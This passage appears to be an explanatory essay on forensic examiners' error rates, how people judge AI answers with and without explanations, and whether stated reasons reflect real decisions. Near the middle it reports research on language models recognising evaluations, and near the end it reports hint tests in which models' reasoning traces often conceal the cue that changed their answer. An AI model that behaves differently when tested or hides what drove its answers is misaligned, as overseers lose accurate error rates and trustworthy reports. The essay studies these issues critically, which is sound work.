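$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{3628}{k}p^k(1-p)^{3628-k}=0.05$$

The solution is p ≈ 0.33%, or 1 in 306, which is the upper 95% confidence bound. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good or better would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

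PCAST chose the bound because underestimating the error rate could send innocent people to prison. That is a reasonable concern, but 1 in 604 is still the best estimate. Jurors could hear both figures, since a juror who hears only the bound will overestimate how often examiners in the study erred.

The calculation also treats the 3,628 comparisons as independent. Many came from the same examiner or involved the same print, so the bound understates the true uncertainty. For example, if a few examiners make most of the mistakes, the result depends heavily on whether they take part.

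A 2014 Miami-Dade police study found a much higher rate. PCAST counted 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers thought 35 of the 42 were probably clerical errors. Without those, the rate falls to 0.7%. PCAST refused to exclude them, because researchers who are allowed to discard mistakes after seeing the results can make any method look good.

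Its caution seems right, though the higher figure may still be misleading because someone who ticks the wrong box in a study has no colleague to notice it. When second examiners rechecked 15 of the false matches, they confirmed none. But an undetected clerical error in a real case would harm the defendant as much as an error of judgment.

### Firearms examiners and the problem of closed sets

Firearms examiners compare the tiny marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Most early studies of their accuracy used a *closed set*, in which the gun that fired each bullet is always among the options. For example, an examiner might receive test bullets from ten guns and have to say which of the ten fired each of 15 other bullets. An examiner who is unsure can pick the closest match and will often be right. In a real case, the police may have seized the wrong person's gun, and picking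 the closest match would then implicate an innocent owner.

The Department of Justice defends these closed-set studies, arguing that the guns came off the production line one after another, which makes their marks unusually similar, and that evidence in real cases also arrives in groups. Both points are fair, but examiners can still guess that the right gun is always there. PCAST found that closed-set studies had underestimated false positives and inconclusive answers more than 100-fold compared with better designs.

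The one study PCAST accepted, by the Ames Laboratory in 2014, tested 218 examiners on cartridge cases. PCAST put the study's false positive rate at 1 in 66 (1.5%), with an upper bound of 1 in 46. The Department lists the rate for the same study as 1.0%, presumably because PCAST leaves inconclusive answers out of the total.

The Department says that its 20 or so studies had false positive rates between zero and just over 1%, but its own table includes one at 1.7%. According to the notes, this and several other figures are the share of declared matches that were wrong. As with fingerprints, that share can look low simply because most of the test bullets came from the right gun.

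*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* describes a newer and better-designed study, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons and the right gun wasn't always present. The estimated false positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, with upper confidence limits of 1.42% and 1.57%. About 80% of the examiners made no errors on bullets, and a small group made most of the errors, as in the fingerprint studies.

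This partly meets PCAST's demand for a second good study, but neither result covers every kind of evidence. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* that no earlier study had tested how accurately examiners compare damaged bullets. A bullet that has passed through a door and a wall is probably harder to examine than one fired into a water tank.

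### Three ways to count an inconclusive answer

Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of bullets from different guns. They call 1 pair a match, eliminate 49 and find 50 inconclusive. Their error rate could be any of these:

$$\frac{1}{100}=1\%\qquad\frac{1}{50}=2\%\qquad\frac{1+50}{100}=51\%$$

The error rate is 1% when inconclusive answers count as acceptable, 2% when they are left out, and 51% when they count as mistakes because the guns were different.

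The 1% false positive rate is the right one for calculating the likelihood ratio of a declared match, as long as the sensitivity also counts inconclusive answers in the total. If examiners declare a match for 60 of 100 pairs from the same gun, a declared match is 60 times as likely when the guns are the same as when they are different.

PCAST preferred the second method and gave an extreme example. If examiners make 1,000 comparisons, find 990 inconclusive and declare 10 false matches, an error rate of 1% hides the fact that every definite answer was wrong. Reporting the sensitivity alongside the 1% would reveal this, because examiners who never declare a correct match have a sensitivity of zero, which makes the likelihood ratio of their matches zero too.

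Counting inconclusive answers as mistakes shows how often examiners failed to clear an innocent gun owner, who remains a suspect. But it's unfair to the examiner if the bullet was too badly crushed for anyone to tell whether the gun fired it. Ulery and colleagues note that no absolute standard exists for when evidence is good enough to support a conclusion, and that the best available guide is what examiners collectively decide. One compromise would be to count an inconclusive answer as a mistake only if most other examiners correctly eliminated the same pair. If most had done so for 30 of the 50 pairs, the error rate would be 31%.

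None of these methods helps if examiners say "inconclusive" more often in a test than at work. Suppose that in casework they give a definite answer for the 50 difficult pairs and wrongly call 5 of them matches. Their false positive rate at work would then be 6%, and a court that saw only the 1% or 2% from the test would have no warning of this.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Most participants in the 2011 study were volunteers, and examiners who expect to do badly may be less likely to volunteer. Ulery and colleagues replied that a representative sample was impractical because nobody has a list of all the fingerprint examiners in the United States. A court could avoid this possible bias by requiring examiners who testify to take a test themselves.

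The participants also worked without the second examiner and the other checks that many laboratories use. The lack of checks would push the study's error rate above the rate in casework, while the use of volunteers would push it below. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies between laboratories.

Missing answers could also hide mistakes, because examiners may stop answering when the comparisons become difficult. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* develops a statistical method for dealing with missing answers. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note that some examiners in the 2022 study didn't finish. About 9% of the expected 15,600 responses (156 examiners with 100 pairs each) were missing.

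About 1,090 of the missing answers were for pairs of prints from different fingers. If examiners would have made false matches on those pairs ten times as often as on the rest, the overall false positive rate would rise from 0.2% to roughly 0.36%. A declared match would still be strong evidence at that rate. Examiners also couldn't skip a pair or change the order, so they couldn't answer only the easy ones. Missing answers would be a much greater problem in a study where half the participants dropped out.

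### Open and blind proficiency tests

In an *open* proficiency test, examiners know they are taking a test, so they may work more slowly than usual or ask a colleague for help. The tests may also be too easy. Christopher Czyryca, the president of the leading American testing company, told a federal commission, "Easy tests are favored by the community." A laboratory that picks its own test has a reason to prefer an easy one.

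Perfect scores on short tests are also weak evidence. If an examiner makes no mistakes in n independent comparisons, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is the value of p that solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

If an examiner makes no mistakes in 10 different-source comparisons, the 95% upper bound on their false-match rate is 26%. An examiner who wrongly matches one pair in four would still make no mistakes on 10 such pairs about 6% of the time. The bound falls to 11% with 25 comparisons and 3% with 100. Showing that an examiner's false-match rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 comparisons without a mistake, more than most laboratories could ask of one person. Perfect scores impressed some mock jurors, but jurors need to know how long the test was to judge what such a score shows.

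In a blind test, a supervisor slips a made-up case in among the real ones. Inspectors test airport security the same way, by sending fake bombs through the scanners. PCAST hoped large laboratories would widely use blind tests within five years, but did not require them because nobody had yet worked out suitable procedures. A convincing fake case needs physical evidence, paperwork and a plausible story from the police. Ulery and colleagues thought blind tests would be easier where casework is fully electronic.

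Examiners don't seem to be a major obstacle to blind testing. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (Gardner and Neuman, 2023) found that examiners had no particularly strong views about it, and that those whose laboratories already did it liked it more. They may have come to like it as they got used to it, or laboratories with willing examiners may have been the first to try it.

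The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that blind testing is possible. In 144 blind cases with 376 fingerprints, its examiners made no false matches but missed many of the true sources. In 51 blind firearms cases, its examiners reached no wrong conclusions but answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where a correct answer existed.

These results suggest that examiners are cautious in ordinary work as well as in studies, but they can't show that the false positive rate is negligible. Even if each of the 376 prints had been a separate opportunity for a false match, a true rate of 0.8% would be compatible with there being none. The real upper bound is higher, because examiners can't falsely match a print they set aside as unusable.

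The examiners' error rate in the firearms test also depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. It is zero if they are acceptable and about 40% if they are mistakes. The result is fairly reassuring for someone deciding whether to believe a match from this laboratory, but less so for someone hoping the laboratory will clear them.

### What changes when examiners recognise a test

Real cases come with information that studies leave out, and it can change an examiner's conclusions. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case five years earlier. The researchers falsely said that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in a well-known case, and asked the examiners to ignore this. Four of the five no longer declared a match. The experiment was tiny, but the prints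 were the same as before, so the story probably changed the examiners' conclusions.

Police information could push examiners the other way. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* warns that examiners put innocent suspects at greater risk if they declare matches more readily when the case against a suspect seems strong. It adds that little is known about the thresholds examiners use in casework.

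Even a slightly lower threshold in casework could make a reported match much weaker evidence. Under the signal detection formulas, the 2022 study's hit rate of 62.6% and false positive rate of 0.2% give a d′ of about 3.2. If the same examiners kept this level of skill but lowered their threshold by half a standard deviation at work, they would recognise 79% of true matches, but their false positive rate would rise to about 0.9%. The likelihood ratio of a match would fall from about 300 to about 90. The bell-curve model may not be accurate for such rare errors, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on it.

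Scurich and colleagues reported in 2025 that examiners gave more inconclusive answers when they recognised a test. If so, open tests and black-box studies underestimate error rates in casework, because examiners who know they are being tested avoid some difficult decisions they would otherwise get wrong. Critics dispute the finding, and it has another possible explanation. Evidence that looks odd may both reveal the test and be harder to compare. A laboratory could check this by giving similar examiners the same evidence, announcing the test to half of them and disguising it as casework for the rest.

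AI models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell evaluations from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is now old, and recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. To check, developers can take real requests from users, wait until the correct answers are known, and compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate on equally difficult test questions. If the model makes more mistakes on the real requests, an overseer should rely on its error rate there and not on the test score.

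## Experiments on people who judge AI decisions with and without explanations

In experiments with AI advice, the researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, whereas mock trials have no correct verdict. The researchers usually give some people only the AI's answer and others the answer with an explanation, then compare the groups' judgments.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether it was right or wrong. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a 2022 meta-analysis of explainable AI experiments by Schemmer and colleagues showed that listing the features or rules behind a prediction often makes people no more accurate than the prediction alone. However, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) reported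 that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival.

People seem to prefer it when language models explain predictions in prose. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), in which people found a language model's story more convincing than the technical explanation alone at least 90% of the time. The story also generally helped them understand the AI's reasoning, but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI.

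Marusich and colleagues tested whether more persuasive prose would make people less accurate. They gave 320 people short tables of facts about students or about adults in a census, and asked whether each student would pass a class or each adult earned more than a certain amount. People saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it.

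Marusich and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but were no more accurate. Agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't raise agreement any further, perhaps because people noticed the attempt to persuade them. Accuracy didn't fall either, though the researchers had predicted it would.

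The explanations may not have improved accuracy because participants in this task could already see the facts they discussed, such as a student's absences and study time. The explanations therefore added little that could expose a wrong prediction. An explanation of a long calculation, by contrast, contains steps the reader hasn't seen.

### Five versions of an exam answer

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues used calculations of this sort and compared most of the kinds of text that users of language models see. One group read the full reasoning trace, and another read a summary of it. A third read a *one-sided* explanation, which argued that the answer was correct, and a fourth read a *two-sided* explanation, which gave arguments for and against. A fifth saw only the answer. Each group had 25 people, who judged the AI's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry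 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
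| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and acceptance threshold (c), calculated from the acceptance rates. People who saw only the answer did barely better than guessing. Discrimination was higher with every kind of explanation, and the threshold was clearly lower with traces and one-sided explanations.

Palod and colleagues conclude that both traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. This is partly right for one-sided explanations. People who read them accepted four percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also almost 14 points more of the right ones. The conclusion doesn't fit the traces, because people who read those were as accurate as people who read two-sided explanations.

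The paper also says that only the two-sided format led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but by its own figures, summaries did too. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also lower in every group that saw more than the answer. It was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations.

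This still doesn't establish that traces are informative, because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's advantage in d′ over the answer alone would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. The interval for the two-sided explanation is almost the same. Either format might improve discrimination a lot or not at all. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone.

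Palod and colleagues also ran regressions that account for differences between people and between problems. Of 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance between the two-sided format and the other formats, two were statistically significant at the usual threshold. The odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided format, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for making 12 comparisons. In the paper's simpler comparisons of the same rates, both confidence intervals include zero. The two-sided format didn't significantly outperform traces on any measure of accuracy or acceptance.

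So the experiment gives some reason to prefer two-sided explanations to one-sided ones, but little reason to prefer them to traces. If the differences in the table are real, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation would depend on how often the AI is right. If it were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge correctly 69% of the time with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations. Someone who accepted every answer without reading the explanations would be correct 80% of the time. Overseers like these would therefore make the system worse, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

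### When an explanation feels helpful

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that people who read one-sided explanations found them helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones. For traces, the numbers were 62 and 51. The likelihood ratios for finding an explanation helpful are therefore

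$$\frac{84/100}{82/100}\approx1.02\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{62/100}{51/100}\approx1.22$$

Finding a one-sided explanation helpful was almost no evidence that the answer was right. Finding a trace helpful was slightly stronger evidence, though the gap of 11 in 100 could be due to chance. Yet people treated it as strong evidence, accepting 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't.

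The one-sided explanations got the most "helpful" ratings and the traces got the fewest, although only the traces came from the model that had solved the problems. People seem to have rated how clear the text was, since they could not know how the AI had really reached its answer.

It is less clear why two-sided explanations would help. For the integral with the exponential in the denominator, the AI's answer was right, and the case against it mostly lists mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong and arriving at option B, without identifying one in the solution. If the case against a wrong answer usually names the actual mistake, a careful reader can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it also lists only possible mistakes, the format can make people more cautious but no better at telling which answers are right. Researchers could test this by having mathematicians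 mark which objections are true, without telling them which answers are right.

### Doctors, lay people and skin lesions

What readers already know affects how much they gain from an explanation. In the exam experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 47% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. People who said they knew the answer were most accurate without an explanation, at 80%. These subgroups are small, and people chose their own category, so a larger experiment with real experts is a better guide.

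*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on identifying skin conditions from images. Some saw only an AI's diagnosis, while others also saw a language model's explanation or pictures of similar conditions.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. We would expect both results if explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's diagnosis. Lay people also often became more confident after reading an explanation, whether or not the AI was right.

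Lay people often found the deliberately poor explanations convincing, and vague or generic ones even more so, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Vague explanations may be more convincing because they give the reader nothing definite to compare with the picture. For example, a reader could look for "an irregular border with three colours" and find it missing, but could hardly disprove "features consistent with this condition".

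Doctors resisted wrong advice much better. Their accuracy rose by 25.8% with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 17.7% when an explanation came with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it might be chance, or the explanations might have done some harm that 153 doctors were too few to confirm. MIT IMES's summary says that clinicians performed best without explanations, which is true of the averages but overstates the certainty. It also says that wrong advice didn't mislead them, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, says that the persuasive effect weakens sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

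Explanations did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy better, so they had a better idea of when they were likely to be right. This can be valuable even if it doesn't change the diagnosis, because an unsure doctor can order a biopsy or ask a specialist. The result also fits the argument that a text can give a doctor evidence while merely persuading a layperson.

Marusich and colleagues cite a misinformation experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025), in which a language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than its honest ones did. If wrong answers come with more convincing explanations than right ones, the likelihood ratio falls below 1, and an overseer who knew this should become less confident in the decision after reading a convincing explanation. Most AI systems aren't trying to deceive their users, but this case shows that a persuasive explanation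 can be evidence against a decision as well as weak evidence for it.

### Explanations that are easier to check than the problem

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help when checking them takes less work than solving the problem. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. On this account, over-reliance is partly a choice, so a better explanation or a larger reward for accuracy can reduce it.

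*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found very different results for two kinds of puzzle. In one experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles that required inferring a missing panel from the pattern in the others. They chose an answer and could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
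| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate, but they became more confident only at the last stage, when the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. This increase in confidence was therefore unjustified, although it was small and so was the group of students.

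A second experiment on these puzzles had 100 participants in five groups. People who read a language model's explanation accepted 84% of the AI's correct answers, but when the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer only 16% of the time. Those who instead saw the probability the AI gave each option did so 38% of the time. The differences in how often people corrected the AI's errors just missed statistical significance. Explanations may have done poorly because readers have to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture, which may be almost as hard as solving the puzzle.

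The researchers' experiment with law school admission questions gave the opposite result. Explanations by ChatGPT-5 helped people recognise both its right and its wrong answers. People who read them reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 55.5% for those who read explanations by human experts. They also did better than the AI by itself, which was right on 60% of the questions. An explanation of an argument is probably easier to check than a verbal account of a picture, because the reader can compare it with the text of the question.

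This is the most encouraging result for explanations, but it comes from 20 students per group and a single set of ten questions. Only four of the AI's answers were wrong, and a visible flaw in the explanations for one or two of them could account for much of the effect. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with law school admission questions, in which Bo and colleagues (2025) found that people who had a language model's help were 4% less accurate than the model alone. Repeating the student experiment with a few hundred questions would show whether the newer model's explanations are easier to check.

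The probabilities were little use on the law school questions, because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Probabilities need testing against known answers just as prose explanations do, even though an overseer might expect a number to be more objective.

Users can also check an answer against outside sources. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions. But people relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Inconsistencies are useful evidence if they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Training a model to write smoother explanations could remove these inconsistencies, and the warning they give users, without correcting the answers.

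How the sources helped is less clear. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the links. Those few may have been enough to lower the average. If so, most users gained nothing from the sources, and some may have taken a link they never opened as a sign that the answer was right.

### Whether people read the explanation

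People also often skip the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's prediction, usually with an explanation, and gave a final answer. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling readers to choose the wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers concluded that the hidden instruction was a bad test of whether people took the task seriously. It appeared in the easiest case in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Participants who decided quickly were also no less accurate than those who took their time.

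The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on explanations to catch errors, because participants spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. If a person and an AI make the same mistake, the explanation may be the only thing that could reveal it, but the person is least likely to read it closely then.

Skimming may also help explain why longer explanations raised only people's confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. People can see at a glance that an explanation is long and detailed, but they have to read it to find an error.

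### Stated trust and actual reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI and treat the answer as a sign of what they will do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same*, using the same graduation task with 298 people, some of whom had also been in the 2025 analysis. The correlation between people's stated trust in the AI and how often they agreed with it was only 0.25, so stated trust accounted for about 6% of the variance in agreement.

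People who thought they knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI, but they didn't follow it more often. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, but they raised stated trust slightly when people had to make their own prediction first and lowered it slightly when people saw the AI's prediction immediately. The explanations listed only the three facts that best fitted the prediction, so these results may not apply to explanations a language model writes in prose.

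Greater trust and confidence are good news only if people also become better at spotting an AI's mistakes, which studies that report only trust or confidence don't measure. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) had 116 clinicians diagnose skin lesions without help, then with an AI's diagnoses, and finally with explanations as well. Because everyone saw the explanations last, practice could also have raised the clinicians' confidence.

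Making people decide before they see the AI's answer is a popular remedy for over-reliance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* mentions it as a suggestion from the dermatology study, and Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance. But in the 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high when people had to decide first. They suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's answer.

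This evidence is too weak to justify abandoning the remedy. The AI made only four mistakes, which were the same for every participant, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. But because the results conflict, a hospital or company should test the procedure with its own staff before relying on it.

### Fitting the explanation to the user's trust

Explanations may help more if they appear only when the user needs them. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

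People's trust in the AI at the end of one problem predicted whether they accepted its answer on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. So medical training didn't prevent over-reliance in doctors who had come to trust the AI.

Srinivasan and Thomason then added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, or reasons to doubt the answer when trust was above 8. At those moments, the supporting explanations reduced wrongful rejections by 13–31%, and the reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Both also made final decisions more accurate. Showing the same texts on every problem helped less and sometimes did harm. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than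 doctors who never saw any.

Srinivasan and Thomason add the share of right answers that people reject to the share of wrong answers that they accept, and this total fell. But it can fall just because an extreme threshold moves towards the middle, even if people get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1 and accepts answers far too readily, with c at −1. They reject 7% of right answers and accept 69% of wrong ones, a total of 76%. If reasons for doubt only move c to 0, both figures become 31% and the total falls to 62%, although d′ is still 1.

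An explanation could therefore be useful even if its content is worthless as evidence, as long as it appears when the user trusts the AI too much or too little. Some of the effect may have come from the delay rather than the content, because people who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In a separate test, a forced ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. An experiment that gave everyone the same pause would separate the effect of the content from the effect of the delay.

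The comparisons also leave out the moments when trust was neither low nor high. Explanations can change people's trust, so the groups may have reached low or high trust at different points and for different reasons, which makes the comparisons less reliable than random assignment would suggest. A version of the experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1, gave similar results, with over-reliance at high trust falling from 56.4% to 42.4%, but each group had only 30 people.

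To use this method outside an experiment, an AI system would have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring this from the record of right and wrong answers, and none identified moments of low or high trust well. A system that could do it would also be able to predict when a user was about to reject its advice. Its developer could use those predictions to correct unreasonable suspicion or to talk users out of justified doubts.

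## Tests of whether explanations reflect how the decision was made

An overseer who judges a decision by its stated reasons needs them to be the real reasons. Courts need the same from expert witnesses. In Australia, for example, the common law requires these witnesses to state the reasoning behind an opinion so that the court can work out how far to trust it. Searston and Chin (2019), in *The legal and scientific challenge of black box expertise*, argue that fingerprint examiners and others who compare patterns by eye can't fully state their reasoning because they have little access to how they decide.

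### What examiners can report about their own decisions

Most people who hear "3 × 4" think "12" and can't describe any steps in between. Searston and Chin believe that much expert pattern recognition works this way. Experience makes experts' recognition harder to describe, because they come to rely on their memory of similar cases. Fingerprint experts can tell prints apart even when they have very little time to pick out details. They can also recognise that two prints come from the same person even when the prints come from different fingers and so have different features.

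In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photos of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photos, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had picked it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Picking a face is quick and has little consequence, so an examiner who has studied a print at length probably knows more about their own decision than these people knew about theirs. Searston and Chin accept that examiners may notice where they looked or which features they lined up, but they worry that the features an examiner lists for the court may not be the ones that determined the decision.

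In *Bennett*, a 2005 South Australian case, a fingerprint examiner testified that two prints were identical. Under cross-examination, the examiner mentioned more than 20 similarities but had kept no notes of them. Searston and Chin doubt that a list would have helped. It might have misled the court into thinking that comparing fingerprints just means counting similarities. They would prefer examiners to admit that the judgment is subjective and to report how well experts do on similar prints.

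### Different features, same conclusion

Liu, Mi and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy and reliability of feature selection by Chinese fingerprint examiners*, tested how stable such lists are. At a workshop, 92 examiners marked the features of the same difficult print on two different days. They marked about eight features each on the first day and ten on the second, but on average only about six were the same. One examiner marked 11 features both times, but three of them were different on the second day. Comparing only the counts therefore misses some of the disagreement. Buscaglia (2016) reports the same problem between examiners, who can mark similar numbers of features but choose very different ones.

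A change in the instructions probably explains part of the difference between the two days. On the first day, Liu and colleagues asked only for features the examiners were confident about, and on the second they introduced a colour code that allowed less certain ones. But even the confident choices were often wrong. When an expert checked the 762 features from the first day against a clear print from the same finger, 196 (26%) weren't there.

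Examiners also revise their analysis of a print once they see the one they are comparing it with. Dror, Champod and colleagues (*Cognitive Issues in Fingerprint Analysis*, 2011) found that the second print affected how experts analysed the first, and that experts were inconsistent with their own earlier analyses even without it. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, 2014) used software that made 170 examiners mark the crime-scene print before seeing the other print, then recorded any revisions. In 90.3% of the cases in which examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted features after seeing the second print.

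Some of these revisions are reasonable, because a clear print can help an examiner notice a real detail in a blurred one. They can also be circular, as when the FBI's examiner mistakenly saw features in the Madrid print that existed only in Mayfield's. In the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. But a court can't identify a false match from the presence of revisions, because nine out of ten matches involve them. An extreme number of revisions might indicate a false match, but one case is too few to tell.

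Some evidence suggests that the marked features do matter to the decision. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, also from 2014, Ulery and colleagues found that the number of matching features an examiner marked was strongly associated with whether they declared a match. That number was a fairly weak predictor of another examiner's decision.

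This seems to be evidence against Searston and Chin, but the decision could also have produced the count of matching features. British fingerprint examiners once worked under a standard of 16 matching features. According to an older study that Ulery and colleagues cite, they reached an "inner conviction" first and then used the suspect's print to "tease the points out" of the blurred print. A count made this way would agree with the decision every time without having caused it.

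Fingerprint examiners' conclusions are more consistent than their lists of the features they relied on. Examiners repeated 89% of their matches in the retest by Ulery and colleagues, and false matches are rare. The retest used different prints from the marking studies and didn't record features, so it can't show that an examiner reached the same conclusion twice using different features. But it fits Searston and Chin's view that accurate conclusions don't require consistent marking. If a court rejected every match whose list of features contained a mistake, it would probably lose many correct matches.

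### The hint test

Language models are easier to study than examiners because researchers can repeat a question with one change, without the first answer affecting the second. In a *hint test*, researchers ask a question by itself and then repeat it with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

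Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 on models that are now obsolete. In one version, they gave the models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, and their explanations gave other reasons for the choice. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

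More recent models seem to disclose hints more often, but it is hard to say how much more. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B with several types of hint, and scored the traces with both a Claude Sonnet model and a separate scoring pipeline.

| Type of hint | Disclosed, according to Sonnet | Disclosed, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (social pressure) | 35.5% | 68.6% |
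| Sycophancy (social pressure) | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader (rule-breaking) | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical (rule-breaking) | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Sonnet's count, models disclose breaking rules more often than yielding to social pressure. This finding depends on the scorer, because sycophancy hints rank near the bottom for disclosure in Sonnet's scoring but at the top in the pipeline's. The two scorers may have defined disclosure differently. If a trace includes "the user thinks it's B" and then argues for B on other grounds, a lenient scorer could count this as disclosure and a strict one could reject it. Disclosure rates also vary widely between models. By Sonnet's count, GPT-OSS-120B disclosed consistency hints only 16.7% of the time. A single "faithfulness rate" for language models therefore means little unless the model, the hint and the scoring rule are also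 reported.

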